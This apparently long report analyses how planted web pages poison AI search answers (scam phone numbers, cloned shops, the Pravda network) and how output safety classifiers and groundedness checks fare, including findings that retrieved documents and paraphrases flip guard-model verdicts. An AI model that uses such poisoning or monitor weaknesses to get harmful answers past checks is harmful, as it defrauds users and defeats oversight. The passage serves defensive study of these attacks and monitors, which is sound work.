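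The figure of 374 counts the brands that the researchers' own system detected as targets of the attackers. It doesn't count brands for which a chatbot gave out a fraudulent number, and it gives no exposure rate. ilSoftware.it notes that the figure comes from the security company and is not an independent census. Kurir reports that the researchers found tens of thousands of pages, but that nobody knows the campaign's full extent or the number of victims.

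Google and OpenAI both declined the researchers' reports. Google said misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays people for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed the case because the results were not reproducible, as a model's answers vary between queries. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) gives the same account of both replies, citing the magazine Israel Defense. Some of the impersonated companies also disclaimed responsibility, since nobody had broken into their systems.

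Google's reply was about which programme handles a report, and Google didn't dispute that the answers occurred. It has separate policies on web spam. OpenAI's reply raises a real difficulty, but its conclusion is doubtful. Suppose a fraudulent number appears in 5% of answers to a question. An employee who asks the question ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing the number (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Yet if 10,000 customers ask, about 500 of them receive it. A fair test of such a report would repeat the question many times and estimate how often the number appears, as with any intermittent fault.

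Fraudsters also plant fake shops on the web. Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found that ChatGPT's shopping results linked to cloned websites of two British retailers, the shoe and bag seller Russell & Bromley and the furnishings chain Dunelm. The clones offered discounts of up to 80%, took payment and delivered nothing. Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its new owner, Next, absorbed it, so the brand no longer had an official site to compete with the clones. Dunelm did have one, so a missing official site can't explain both cases.

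Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that the language model itself might have been "poisoned", but OpenAI's fix is more consistent with poisoned search results. According to TechSpot's *PSA*, OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company had removed the sites from its search index. That would stop retrieval poisoning, but it wouldn't remove anything the model had learned in training.

Much of a poisoned answer can be accurate. Graphika, a company that investigates online manipulation, found an AI Overview that listed a scammer's number as a "key contact" among legitimate guidance. The campaign targeted people who wanted to report fraud, and the numbers appeared in searches for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App support. People who have just lost money and want it back quickly are easier targets than most, and the accurate advice makes the scammer's number look more trustworthy.

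An AI system can give a wrong phone number without any fraud, because the company has changed its number, the number belongs to another department, or the model made it up. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, measured errors of any origin. Perplexity and Google's AI Mode supplied a number in 99% of its tests and ChatGPT in 97%. A system that nearly always gives a number will presumably give a planted one when it finds nothing better.

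### Two readings of the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that translate and republish material from pro-Kremlin sources in bulk. It is the subject of the best-known dispute over whether planted text changes AI answers on politics. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argues that planted text does change them. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and reported an audit of ten leading AI tools. The tools repeated false claims from the network in 33% of answers. Seven cited its articles directly, according to the news site Nukta.

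On this reading, the network publishes for machines, so that search tools will retrieve its articles or developers will train models on them. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Moscow and became a propagandist there, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence of intent but poor evidence of success, since people who run such campaigns have an interest in exaggerating their influence to the officials who pay for them.

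Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer data voids as a different explanation. A data void is a topic with few reliable pages, so a search returns whatever exists. They tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 in April 2025 through the ordinary web interfaces. Of the 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned false claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five were based on obscure details in Pravda articles. They entered every prompt in four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

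Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Gemini had the highest rate, 13.5% in both cities, which works out to 14 of the 21. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot. Only four of those answers used the link to support the false claim. NewsGuard's specific prompts produced 14 of the 34, and the researchers' own obscure prompts produced the other 20. If the network had influenced the chatbots broadly, its links should also have appeared in answers about the well-known claims.

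Differences in method explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding rules, for using obscure prompts meant to get round safety filters, and for including in its 33% some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own coding sets a high bar for counting an answer as supporting disinformation. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim, a third presented its articles as one side of "conflicting reports". They coded these answers as not supporting disinformation, although such answers leave the reader thinking that a fabricated story might be true. The two teams also tested different chatbots and used mostly different prompts, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap each factor explains.

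An earlier NewsGuard audit gives another reason for caution. In June 2024, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) also reported that chatbots repeated false stories in a third of answers, but it covered a different network, a set of fake local news sites that Dougan had created. Two quite different operations gave almost the same figure, which may mean that the figure depends heavily on how the auditors write their prompts.

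The two explanations overlap. A void leads to a false answer only if somebody publishes something false in it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda is exploiting voids, because it republishes material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They acknowledge that they can't fully exclude a campaign aimed at particular queries. Even without such a campaign, though, a network with millions of articles will fill many voids.

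Some experiments would separate the two readings better than another audit of the same kind:

| Experiment | If the number of planted pages matters most | If the lack of reliable pages matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about claims that the media have covered widely | The false claim still appears often | The false claim rarely appears |
| Publish accurate pages on a neglected topic | Little changes | False answers become rarer |
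| Remove the network's pages and leave the gap | False answers become rarer | Other poor sources take their place |

The study by Alyukov and colleagues amounts to a small version of the experiment in the first row, and its result favours the data-void reading. The other two experiments would be stronger because they change one condition and hold the rest steady. Asking each question with web search on and off would separate the effects of retrieval and training, as it did in Burke's test. Citations can't separate them, because a model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without linking to any Pravda site. In the study, 17 of the 21 supporting answers did not use a Pravda link as support.

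For retrieval, the data-void explanation fits the other cases fairly well. Hot-dog contests, an invented deodorant and a shoe seller without a website are all subjects with few or no reliable pages. A void can also exist for a specific question about a well-covered subject. Each airline has an official contact page and may publish plenty about its flights, but it may have nothing that matches "phone number to correct a misspelled name on a ticket", and a fraudster can write a page for exactly those words.

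### What nobody has measured

These cases show that a person with no special access can publish a page and, between a day and three weeks later, find a widely used AI system repeating its claim. Germain, Burke and Makosiewicz did this independently, with different subjects and systems, and fraudsters have done it for money. Some systems resisted some tests, but none has a published record of resisting all of them.

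How often this happens to ordinary users is a separate question, and the tests can't answer it. A rough calculation shows why:

share of all answers that repeat planted claims = share of questions that an attacker has targeted × attack success rate on those questions

Every planted-page test sets the first factor to 1, because testers ask about the pages they planted. Suppose a system gives the attacker's answer to 20% of targeted questions. If attackers have targeted one question in 1,000, the planted claims reach 0.02% of all answers. If they have targeted one in 20, the share is 1%. The test result is compatible with both shares. Burke got four hits in 17 queries, but she could have raised that proportion by asking more narrow questions or lowered it by asking more general ones.

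Audits with larger samples have the same limit. The Searchless Journal's *Can a Fake Brand Win in AI Search?* describes a test for the trade publication Search Engine Land. Bogdan Babiak's team published material on a fictional brand and collected 15,835 answers to 825 prompts from five systems in a month. Collecting that many answers smooths out the differences between runs but doesn't make the prompts a sample of what people ask.

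Differences between runs matter in the small tests. Alyukov and colleagues compared separate instances of each chatbot given the same prompt. Two instances differed in whether they supported a false claim in 3% to 4% of comparisons for ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok-2, but in 17% for Gemini. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found differences of up to 53% in older systems. A single screenshot therefore proves little more than that an answer occurred once. The 416 answers are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 13 prompts and the researchers collected them all on a single day in April 2025.

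Commercial interest affects which results the public sees. Vigilance and Aurascape are security companies, Ahrefs sells marketing tools, and Dataiads follows its account of the deodorant test with advice to run monthly audits of what AI models recommend. This doesn't make their observations false, and anyone can check that a page exists or call a phone number. But companies choose what to look for, and they have less reason to publish a test in which every chatbot ignored the planted page. Notopoulos, a journalist, published a rare negative result when her attempt failed.

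Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, cited a company's own blog post ranking that company first in roughly 44% of cases. This is useful evidence that self-interested pages often reach the model. The figure measures who wrote the page, not whether its claim was false, and it covers only questions about the best product.

A real estimate would need a random sample of questions that people had typed, the passages the system retrieved for each, enough repeated runs to catch answers that appear only occasionally, and someone to check the answers against independent evidence. The companies that run the chatbots hold the questions and the retrieval records. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that these companies should publish aggregated data on how people use their products, which would at least show how often users ask the narrow questions on which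 planted pages do best.

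## Output classifiers, and how retrieved documents change their verdicts

An output classifier, a popular way to check a drafted answer, is a separate model that reads the draft before delivery and labels it safe or unsafe under a written policy. Developers also call these models guardrails or guard models, and built most of them to catch abuse, assistance with crimes and similar material, which a poisoned answer usually doesn't contain.

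### From a written policy to a verdict

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and many later classifiers work in much the same way. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how they took a small Llama 2 model and trained it further on a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The classifier's input has four parts:

- the policy, a numbered list of categories with a plain description of what each one forbids
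- the task, which is to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply
- the conversation
- the format of the verdict

The second part matters because a harmless question can get a harmful reply. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant recommends stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply falls under the criminal planning category.

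The verdict begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and an unsafe verdict then lists the categories. Before it writes the first word, the model assigns a probability to each possible word, and the probability of "unsafe" serves as the score. The operator chooses a threshold η. For a question q and a drafted answer a, the rule is

unsafe if p(unsafe | q, a) ≥ η, otherwise safe

Some other moderation tools return a separate score for each category. To compare them with Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues used the highest category score as the overall score. A lower threshold catches more unsafe answers but also flags more harmless ones.

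The operator then decides what to do about an unsafe verdict. It can block the draft and show a refusal, have the model rewrite it, deliver it with a warning, or send it to a person for review. Human review takes minutes at best, so it suits a chatbot only if the answer can wait. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that holds each response until the check has finished, so checking adds to the user's wait. Uber also runs the classifier in a "shadow mode", which records verdicts on real traffic without acting on them. An operator can use these records to see how many ordinary answers a policy would block before enforcing it.

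Newer classifiers cover more languages and offer more than two labels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on 1.19 million examples and covering 119 languages and dialects. Their third label, "controversial", is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context. To find such content, the team trained versions of the classifier on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and looked for texts on which the versions disagreed. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

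Whether strict or loose mode works better depends on whose policy was used to label the texts. On two benchmarks of user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat, but 91.4 and 76.0 on Aegis. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of alerts that are right, on a scale up to 100. Both modes used the same trained classifier, so the difference comes from how broadly each benchmark defines unsafe text.

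Scores for the same classifier can also differ between studies. The Qwen Team gave Llama Guard 4, Meta's 2025 version, an F1 of 42.5 on responses from a benchmark called Safe-RLHF. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it 86.3 on a benchmark also called Safe-RLHF. The two teams' scores for it were within about one point of each other on three other benchmarks. The teams may have selected different examples from Safe-RLHF or labelled them differently. A single accuracy figure is of little use for judging a classifier without the details of the test.

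### Why the false telephone number passes

The traveller's draft gives a number ending in 0199 for the airline's service desk. Llama Guard's original policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The sentence containing the number fits none of them. Although a criminal will answer the call, the sentence doesn't encourage or describe a crime.

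Inan and colleagues trained the classifier to return "safe" in cases like this. They took some unsafe examples, removed the violated categories from the policy, and changed the label to "safe". This taught the classifier to judge a text only by the categories listed in the policy, which lets operators adapt it to their own rules. A "safe" verdict therefore means only that the classifier found no violation of those categories, not that the answer is true or that acting on it is safe.

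Qwen3Guard's policy has eight categories for outputs, and some come closer to covering these false answers. One covers false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, but a false phone number for an airline is none of these. Another covers unauthorised disclosure of personal details, including telephone numbers, but a number that a fraudster wants everyone to call isn't private. A false recommendation of a restaurant or a deodorant fits these categories even less.

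An operator can write a new category, such as "false or fraudulent contact details", and Llama Guard can apply categories it was not trained on. Some policies already list fraud and misinformation. But a category only defines what to flag, and the classifier would still have no evidence about which contact details are right.

A classifier's "fraud" category may also fail to cover answers that would defraud the reader. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a benchmark for RAG systems, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked models for help with fraud and other crimes, then ran three classifiers over the answers. Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud and scams, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.8% and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 16.2%. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33.0% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 15.8%. ShieldGemma's low figure for fraud isn't surprising,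 because its four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content. Even the classifiers that did better on fraud were checking for advice to would-be fraudsters, whereas the traveller is the victim and the draft reads like ordinary customer service.

A policy can instead define what the assistant is for, as Uber's system does with lists of permitted and forbidden subjects. Pal and colleagues report that its false-approved rate, which measures how often a check approves messages it should have stopped, was 4.7%, compared with 25.0% for a general language-model check. This kind of check helps when someone persuades a ride-booking assistant to give medical advice. But it would approve an airline's phone number from a travel assistant whether the number was right or wrong, because giving out such numbers is part of the assistant's job. Pal and colleagues did not test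 attacks that use poisoned documents, and note only that the check might still stop a final answer that broke the policy.

### How many alerts are right

Suppose an operator delivers one million answers and 1 in 1,000 is poisoned. A classifier detects 90% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Answers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
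| Not poisoned | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

There are 10,890 alerts, of which 900 are right, or about 8%. In general, if π is the share of answers that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

How often a classifier's alerts are right depends on how common unsafe answers are. More than half of the responses in the data for Llama Guard were unsafe. With that mixture, the same classifier's alerts would be right 99% of the time. A classifier can therefore score well on a benchmark full of unsafe answers and still do poorly on live traffic, where such answers are rare.

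Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the operator does with an alert. If it blocks every flagged answer, it blocks 11 good answers for each poisoned one. If a person spends two minutes on each alert, the review takes 363 hours. Running a second automatic check on each alert takes much less effort. In that case 8% may be quite useful, because the first check has reduced a million answers to about 11,000.

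The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the alerts to be right at the same detection rate. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but usually detection too. A second classifier with the same rates would leave about 810 true alerts and 100 false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But two models that read the same draft, without evidence about the airline, will probably make many of the same mistakes.

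The assumed 90% is also optimistic for a harm classifier. If the poisoned answers are fluent and polite, the classifier may flag them no more often than other answers. If it flagged 1% of both poisoned and clean answers, it would produce 10 true alerts and 9,990 false ones. Only 0.1% of the alerts would be correct, which is the same as the share of poisoned answers overall. Changing the threshold would not help, because the score would carry no information about poisoning.

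### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Most chatbots display their answers as the model writes them. If a classifier needs the finished answer, either the user has to wait for all of it or the verdict comes after the user has read it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) calls classifying the finished answer full detection, and contrasts it with partial detection, in which a monitor judges incomplete text as it arrives.

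Yu and colleagues describe the choice as a schedule. If an answer has T tokens (words or pieces of words), a finished-answer check runs once, at token T, while a token-by-token check runs T times. The finished-answer check has the full context but comes late. Checking every token makes it possible to stop an answer immediately, but each check works from a fragment, and there may be hundreds of them. Their own classifier, SentGuard, runs at the end of each sentence or similar chunk. Each check covers all the text so far and applies a threshold as before.

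The system keeps each chunk hidden until the classifier has approved it. Meanwhile the model goes on writing the next one, so the two jobs overlap. In a simulation based on answers averaging 160 tokens in 16 chunks, each check took 36 milliseconds:

- One check after the whole answer added 36 milliseconds.
- Pausing the model for a check after every chunk added 576 milliseconds (16 × 36).
- Checking each chunk while the model wrote the next added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, and 102.5 milliseconds at 320 tokens a second, where writing a chunk took slightly less time than checking it.

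These figures include only the time added to writing the answer. At 80 tokens a second, the average answer takes two seconds to write, so a user who has to wait until the finished answer is checked sees nothing for just over two seconds. With the overlapping method, the first words could appear after about 0.16 seconds.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) gives a similar condition for classifiers that check every token. It divides the classifier's time per decision by the generator's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token would reach the user. If it is above 1, the answer appears at roughly the speed of the classifier.

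Besides being fast, a classifier has the difficult task of recognising harm before the answer is complete. The table gives Yu and colleagues' results on WildGuardTest, one of their five benchmarks. In the last column, a safe answer counts as flagged if any of its checks raised an alarm.

| Classifier | Unsafe answers caught within two sentences | Caught within six sentences | Safe answers flagged |
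|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.4% | 47.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.4% | 72.6% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 41.9% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (streaming version) | 52.8% | 67.3% | 4.0% |
| SentGuard | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% |

Yu and colleagues, who developed SentGuard, ran this comparison. They had trained SentGuard on partial answers, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 are general models that worked from instructions alone. How a model is trained seems to matter more than its size. When they trained SentGuard only on complete answers, it caught 61.3% of unsafe answers within two sentences. Versions of SentGuard with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters performed almost identically on another benchmark.

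A classifier made for finished answers can perform poorly on partial ones. On the team's own benchmark, which includes the reasoning that some models write before they answer, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 45.4% of safe answers at some point, while the streaming version flagged 12.6%. Checking an answer more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 16 checks had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 7.7% of safe answers would be flagged at least once. Real checks aren't independent, since each covers the earlier text again, but the risk still accumulates.

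On average across the five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe ones. If the classifier in the earlier example had that false-alarm rate and still detected 90% of the poisoned answers, only about 1.2% of its alerts would be correct. The false-alarm rate on everyday questions may well be lower, because safe answers in a benchmark are often deliberately borderline.

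Early detection helps the traveller little, because the false number comes near the end of a harmless-looking sentence and nothing earlier in the sentence gives a reason to stop. The buffer helps more, because it holds the number back until a check has finished. Once the number is on the screen, the traveller can dial it, and may not read a correction that appears two seconds later.

### How harmless documents lead to unsafe answers

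Harm classifiers are still useful in systems that search the web, because retrieval can make models less safe, as it did for 8 of the 11 models in the experiment mentioned earlier. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) used 5,592 harmful questions to test the models, which included versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model answered first from its own knowledge, and then with the five paragraphs that a keyword-based retriever ranked as the best matches among about 20 million from English Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2 classified the answers.

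The share of Llama-3-8B's answers that were unsafe rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with retrieval. The unsafe answers fell into seven of 16 risk categories without documents and into all 16, including misinformation, with them. Telling the model to use only the documents, rather than also allowing its own knowledge, made little difference.

An and colleagues also judged the retrieved documents, to see whether they explained the unsafe answers. They counted a document as unsafe if both Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B labelled it so, and a set of five as unsafe if it contained at least one such document. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

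| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents did much more harm per question, but they were rare. About 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers with retrieval came from sets of safe documents.

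An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found two patterns. In one, the model put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it turned a document's description of how police track vehicles with GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In the other, the model added dangerous details from its own training, even when its instructions limited it to the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly consists of direct questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. Once the model treats the request as a summary, it may stop refusing and draw on anything it learned in training. This is a hypothesis, and the researchers didn't examine the models' internal workings.

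Gemma's low figures are misleading, because much of its apparent safety with retrieval probably came from failing to use the documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it was right only 42.5% of the time and refused 22.2% of the time.

A more controlled experiment supports only part of this account. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the dangerous answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random documents on safe subjects. Every model gave the most unsafe answers when the documents included the dangerous answer. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often, and Phi-4 gave them slightly more often. Only Qwen 2.5 remained clearly less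 safe than without documents. One of its answers included a note that the documents lacked the information, followed by a list of steps for dispersing a chemical agent.

Random documents gave the safest answers, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the effect. But some of those answers were safe because the models said the documents lacked the information, which isn't the same as refusing to help. The two experiments used different models and questions, and some of the Wikipedia sets that An and colleagues classed as safe may have contained more usable material than the on-topic sets in the later benchmark. Both experiments also depend on classifiers to judge the answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found moderate to substantial agreement between their three judges (Cohen's κ from 0.47 to 0.66) and counted an answer as unsafe only when at least two judges flagged it.

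The questions in these experiments were harmful, unlike the traveller's, and most of the models are small or old. The results support checking the output for harmful content even when an operator trusts the documents. They provide no evidence that the same check would find a false telephone number.

### The same answer with a different verdict

An output classifier is usually a language model too, so retrieved documents might affect its judgement as they affect the model that writes the answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing classifiers the same question and answer with and without the retrieved documents. The documents were harmless, so a classifier that judged only whether the answer was harmful should have given the same verdict both times.

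Write g for the classifier, q for the question, and q⁺ for the question with the retrieved documents added. The answer a doesn't change. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the documents are added:

flip rate = (number of pairs (q, a) for which g(q, a) ≠ g(q⁺, a)) / (number of all pairs)

Measuring the flip rate requires no correct labels, so it is easy to do on a large scale. Without those labels, though, the flip rate doesn't distinguish corrections from mistakes, and a classifier that marked everything as safe would have a perfect flip rate of zero.

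She et al. collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each. Eight language models used these passages to write answers, which gave 54,179 responses after the team left out queries too long for some of the models. Five classifiers then judged every response twice, once with the passages and once without. They were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two of OpenAI's open general models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which the team turned into classifiers with Llama Guard's instructions. The policy they applied had 16 categories, including fraud and misinformation.

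The verdict flipped in 8.4% of cases on average. The rate ranged from about 5% to 15%, and GPT-oss-20B had the highest. To find out whether the changes were for the better, the team labelled 150 flips by hand, 30 for each classifier. In 64% of them the classifier had been right without the documents and wrong with them. The proportion varied widely:

| Classifier | Share of labelled flips that were regressions |
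|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 57% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 73% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 77% |

For Llama Guard 3, the documents corrected more verdicts than they made wrong, although 30 cases are too few for a firm conclusion about any one classifier. Combining the two averages suggests that roughly 5.4% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 3.0% from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2.4 percentage points. This loss is smaller than the flip rate might suggest, but an operator reviewing thousands of alerts would still find it hard to explain why so many verdicts depend on irrelevant paragraphs.

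She and colleagues interpret the regressions as harmful content that the classifiers had caught before and now missed, but their figures suggest that some were new false alarms. After they added 50 flips on answers to safe queries, 63.5% of the 200 flips were regressions. Of the same 200, 46.5% had gone from safe to unsafe, which leaves 53.5% that had gone from unsafe to safe. Missed harmful content can therefore account for at most 53.5% of the flips, so at least a tenth must have been new false alarms.

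A single retrieved document was enough to cause most of the instability. GPT-oss-20B's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one document to 15.5% with eight, and the other classifiers' rates changed less. Replacing relevant documents with random ones lowered the rate by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for every classifier except GPT-oss-120B. Using a retriever that searches by meaning lowered it for four of the five classifiers, but many flips remained. The rate also depended on which model wrote the answer. Answers from Gemma caused the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in GPT-oss-20B, and nobody has explained why.

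Paraphrasing a text can also change a classifier's verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested classifiers on paraphrases that kept the original meaning. Even among texts that the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had confidently labelled unsafe, half of the verdicts flipped, compared with only 0.25% among texts it had confidently labelled safe. This suggests that classifiers respond to wording and surroundings as well as to harmfulness, and that retrieval exposes a weakness they already had.

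Two general remedies helped only slightly. Having GPT-oss-120B reason more before each verdict lowered its flip rate on outputs by about 1.5 points but took much longer. When GPT-oss-20B was given the same change, it ran out of room for its reasoning in about 20% of cases and gave no verdict. Instructing the classifiers to ignore any documents present lowered the flip rate on outputs for all five.

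The documents' effect on input classifiers, which judge the user's question before the model answers, depended on the question. On the harmful queries, verdicts flipped in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of those flips were mistakes. On 1,569 safe queries that merely sound dangerous, about 14% flipped, but only 33% of those flips were mistakes, so the documents reduced false alarms overall. She and colleagues suggest that encyclopaedia text pushes verdicts towards "safe". This would prevent false alarms on innocent questions about sensitive subjects but also make classifiers miss dangerous ones. The benefit on safe queries didn't carry over to output classifiers, where 62% of 50 labelled flips on answers to such queries were mistakes.

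These documents all came from Wikipedia, and their writers weren't trying to influence a classifier. People who try to evade one may flip its verdict more often than harmless documents do by accident, and the flip rate on harmless documents doesn't measure how much more often.

### Whether the classifier should read the documents

These results give an operator a reason to hide the documents from the classifier, since it can't change its verdict in response to documents it never reads. Hiding them also shortens the classifier's prompts and means that text planted in a web page can reach it only through the answer.

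But the same restriction prevents it from judging support. Suppose the airline really moves its service desk to the number ending in 0199. The same draft that was false last week is now true. A classifier that reads only the question and the draft gets the same input both times and gives the same verdict, so it must be wrong once. Better training can't remove this error, because the classifier's input doesn't include what changed.

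Two tests on related problems show how much classifiers can miss without context. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) used 24 situations in which an AI agent's action looked ordinary but would do harm in the circumstances. A pattern-matching filter that read only the action caught none of them, while a language model that also received the circumstances caught all 24. The set is small and purpose-built, but the result follows almost directly from the design. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) used 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one context and an attack in another. A model that read the context labelled both halves correctly in 75.0% of pairs. The best classifier without the context managed 54.2%, and Llama Guard 26.7%.

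Telling the classifier to ignore the retrieved documents is a poor compromise for catching poisoned answers. The documents stay in the prompt, where they can still change the verdict, but the classifier is not supposed to use them as evidence.

A low flip rate, meaning that verdicts rarely change when the documents do, is a sensible goal only for some questions. A classifier that looks for weapon-making instructions in an answer shouldn't change its verdict when someone adds a Wikipedia article about gardening. But a classifier that checks whether the documents support the answer should change its verdict when someone removes the only passage containing a number in the answer. A flip rate of zero would show that this second classifier doesn't work.

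One solution is to separate the tasks. A harm classifier reads the question and the draft answer, while a second checker also reads the retrieved documents and tests each claim against them. Each check can then have its own threshold and action, such as blocking a weapon recipe or rewriting an answer that contains an unsupported number. The operator has to run two checks, though, and gets the false alarms of both. If each wrongly flags 1% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag almost 2%.

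## Checking the answer against its sources

A groundedness check tests whether the retrieved passages support each claim in an answer. It is useful even when no source has been poisoned, because models add claims that their sources don't contain. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public leaderboard from October 2026 that tests how models summarise a supplied document and treats claims the document doesn't support as hallucinations. The latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. A planted claim is harder to catch this way, because one of the retrieved documents does support it.

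### From a draft to a score

Suppose the traveller's draft has four sentences: "The airline's service desk is on the number ending in 0199. It is open 24 hours a day. The airline no longer charges for changing a flight. You will need your booking reference." The fraudster's forum comment contains the first three claims. None of the five passages mentions a booking reference.

The checker first splits the draft into claims that make sense on their own, so "it is open" becomes "the airline's service desk is open". *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that use tools, instructs its judge to rewrite claims this way and to exclude greetings and other remarks without substance. Splitting matters because a checker that reads a long text all at once tends to miss a single wrong detail. In a set of news summaries, Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33 of the 57 unsupported ones, while one of its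 component models, reading each summary whole, caught 21.

Next, the checker pairs each claim with the passages that might be relevant to it and scores each pair. A passage can entail the claim, contradict it or do neither. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim c as supported if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to the given doc, c is true". *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates contradicted claims from ungrounded ones, which the passages don't support but which may still be true.

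The checker then combines the scores. Under the simplest rule, a claim counts as supported if at least one passage entails it, and

groundedness = supported claims / all claims = 3/4 = 0.75

In this ratio, a telephone number counts as much as a remark about booking references. Under the stricter rule in *VAKRA*, a single ungrounded claim makes the whole response ungrounded.

Finally, the system acts on the result by withholding the draft, rewriting it or deleting the unsupported parts. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes systems that check each claim in a loop, sometimes with a further search, and patch or delete what fails. If the traveller's system deletes the unsupported sentence, the score rises to 3/3, but the answer loses the only sentence that didn't come from the fraudster.

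### Three ways to score a claim

The simplest scorers use embeddings, the lists of numbers that many retrievers also compare. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers engineers' questions from three technical specifications. After the model drafts an answer, the system averages the cosine similarity between the whole answer and each retrieved passage. If the average is below 0.5, the user gets a default message instead of the answer. An earlier check compares the question with the passages in the same way, with a threshold of 0.3.

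Averaging can penalise a good answer. The railway system usually retrieves three passages. Suppose an answer comes entirely from one of them, and its similarity is 0.9 with that passage and 0.2 with each of the others. The average is 0.43, so the system rejects the answer. Users reported unnecessary rejections in the first round of testing, and noted an improvement after the team changed the retrieval method and the prompt. Russo and colleagues collected ratings of the assistant as a whole, which don't show how many bad answers the threshold stopped.

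A wrong number causes the opposite error. Two sentences that differ only in "0142" and "0199" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings are probably very close. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) measured the problem on ChatGPT's hallucinations. Sinha set the thresholds for the embedding and entailment methods to catch about 95% of the hallucinated answers, and used the judge's verdicts as given.

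| Method | Hallucinated answers caught | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
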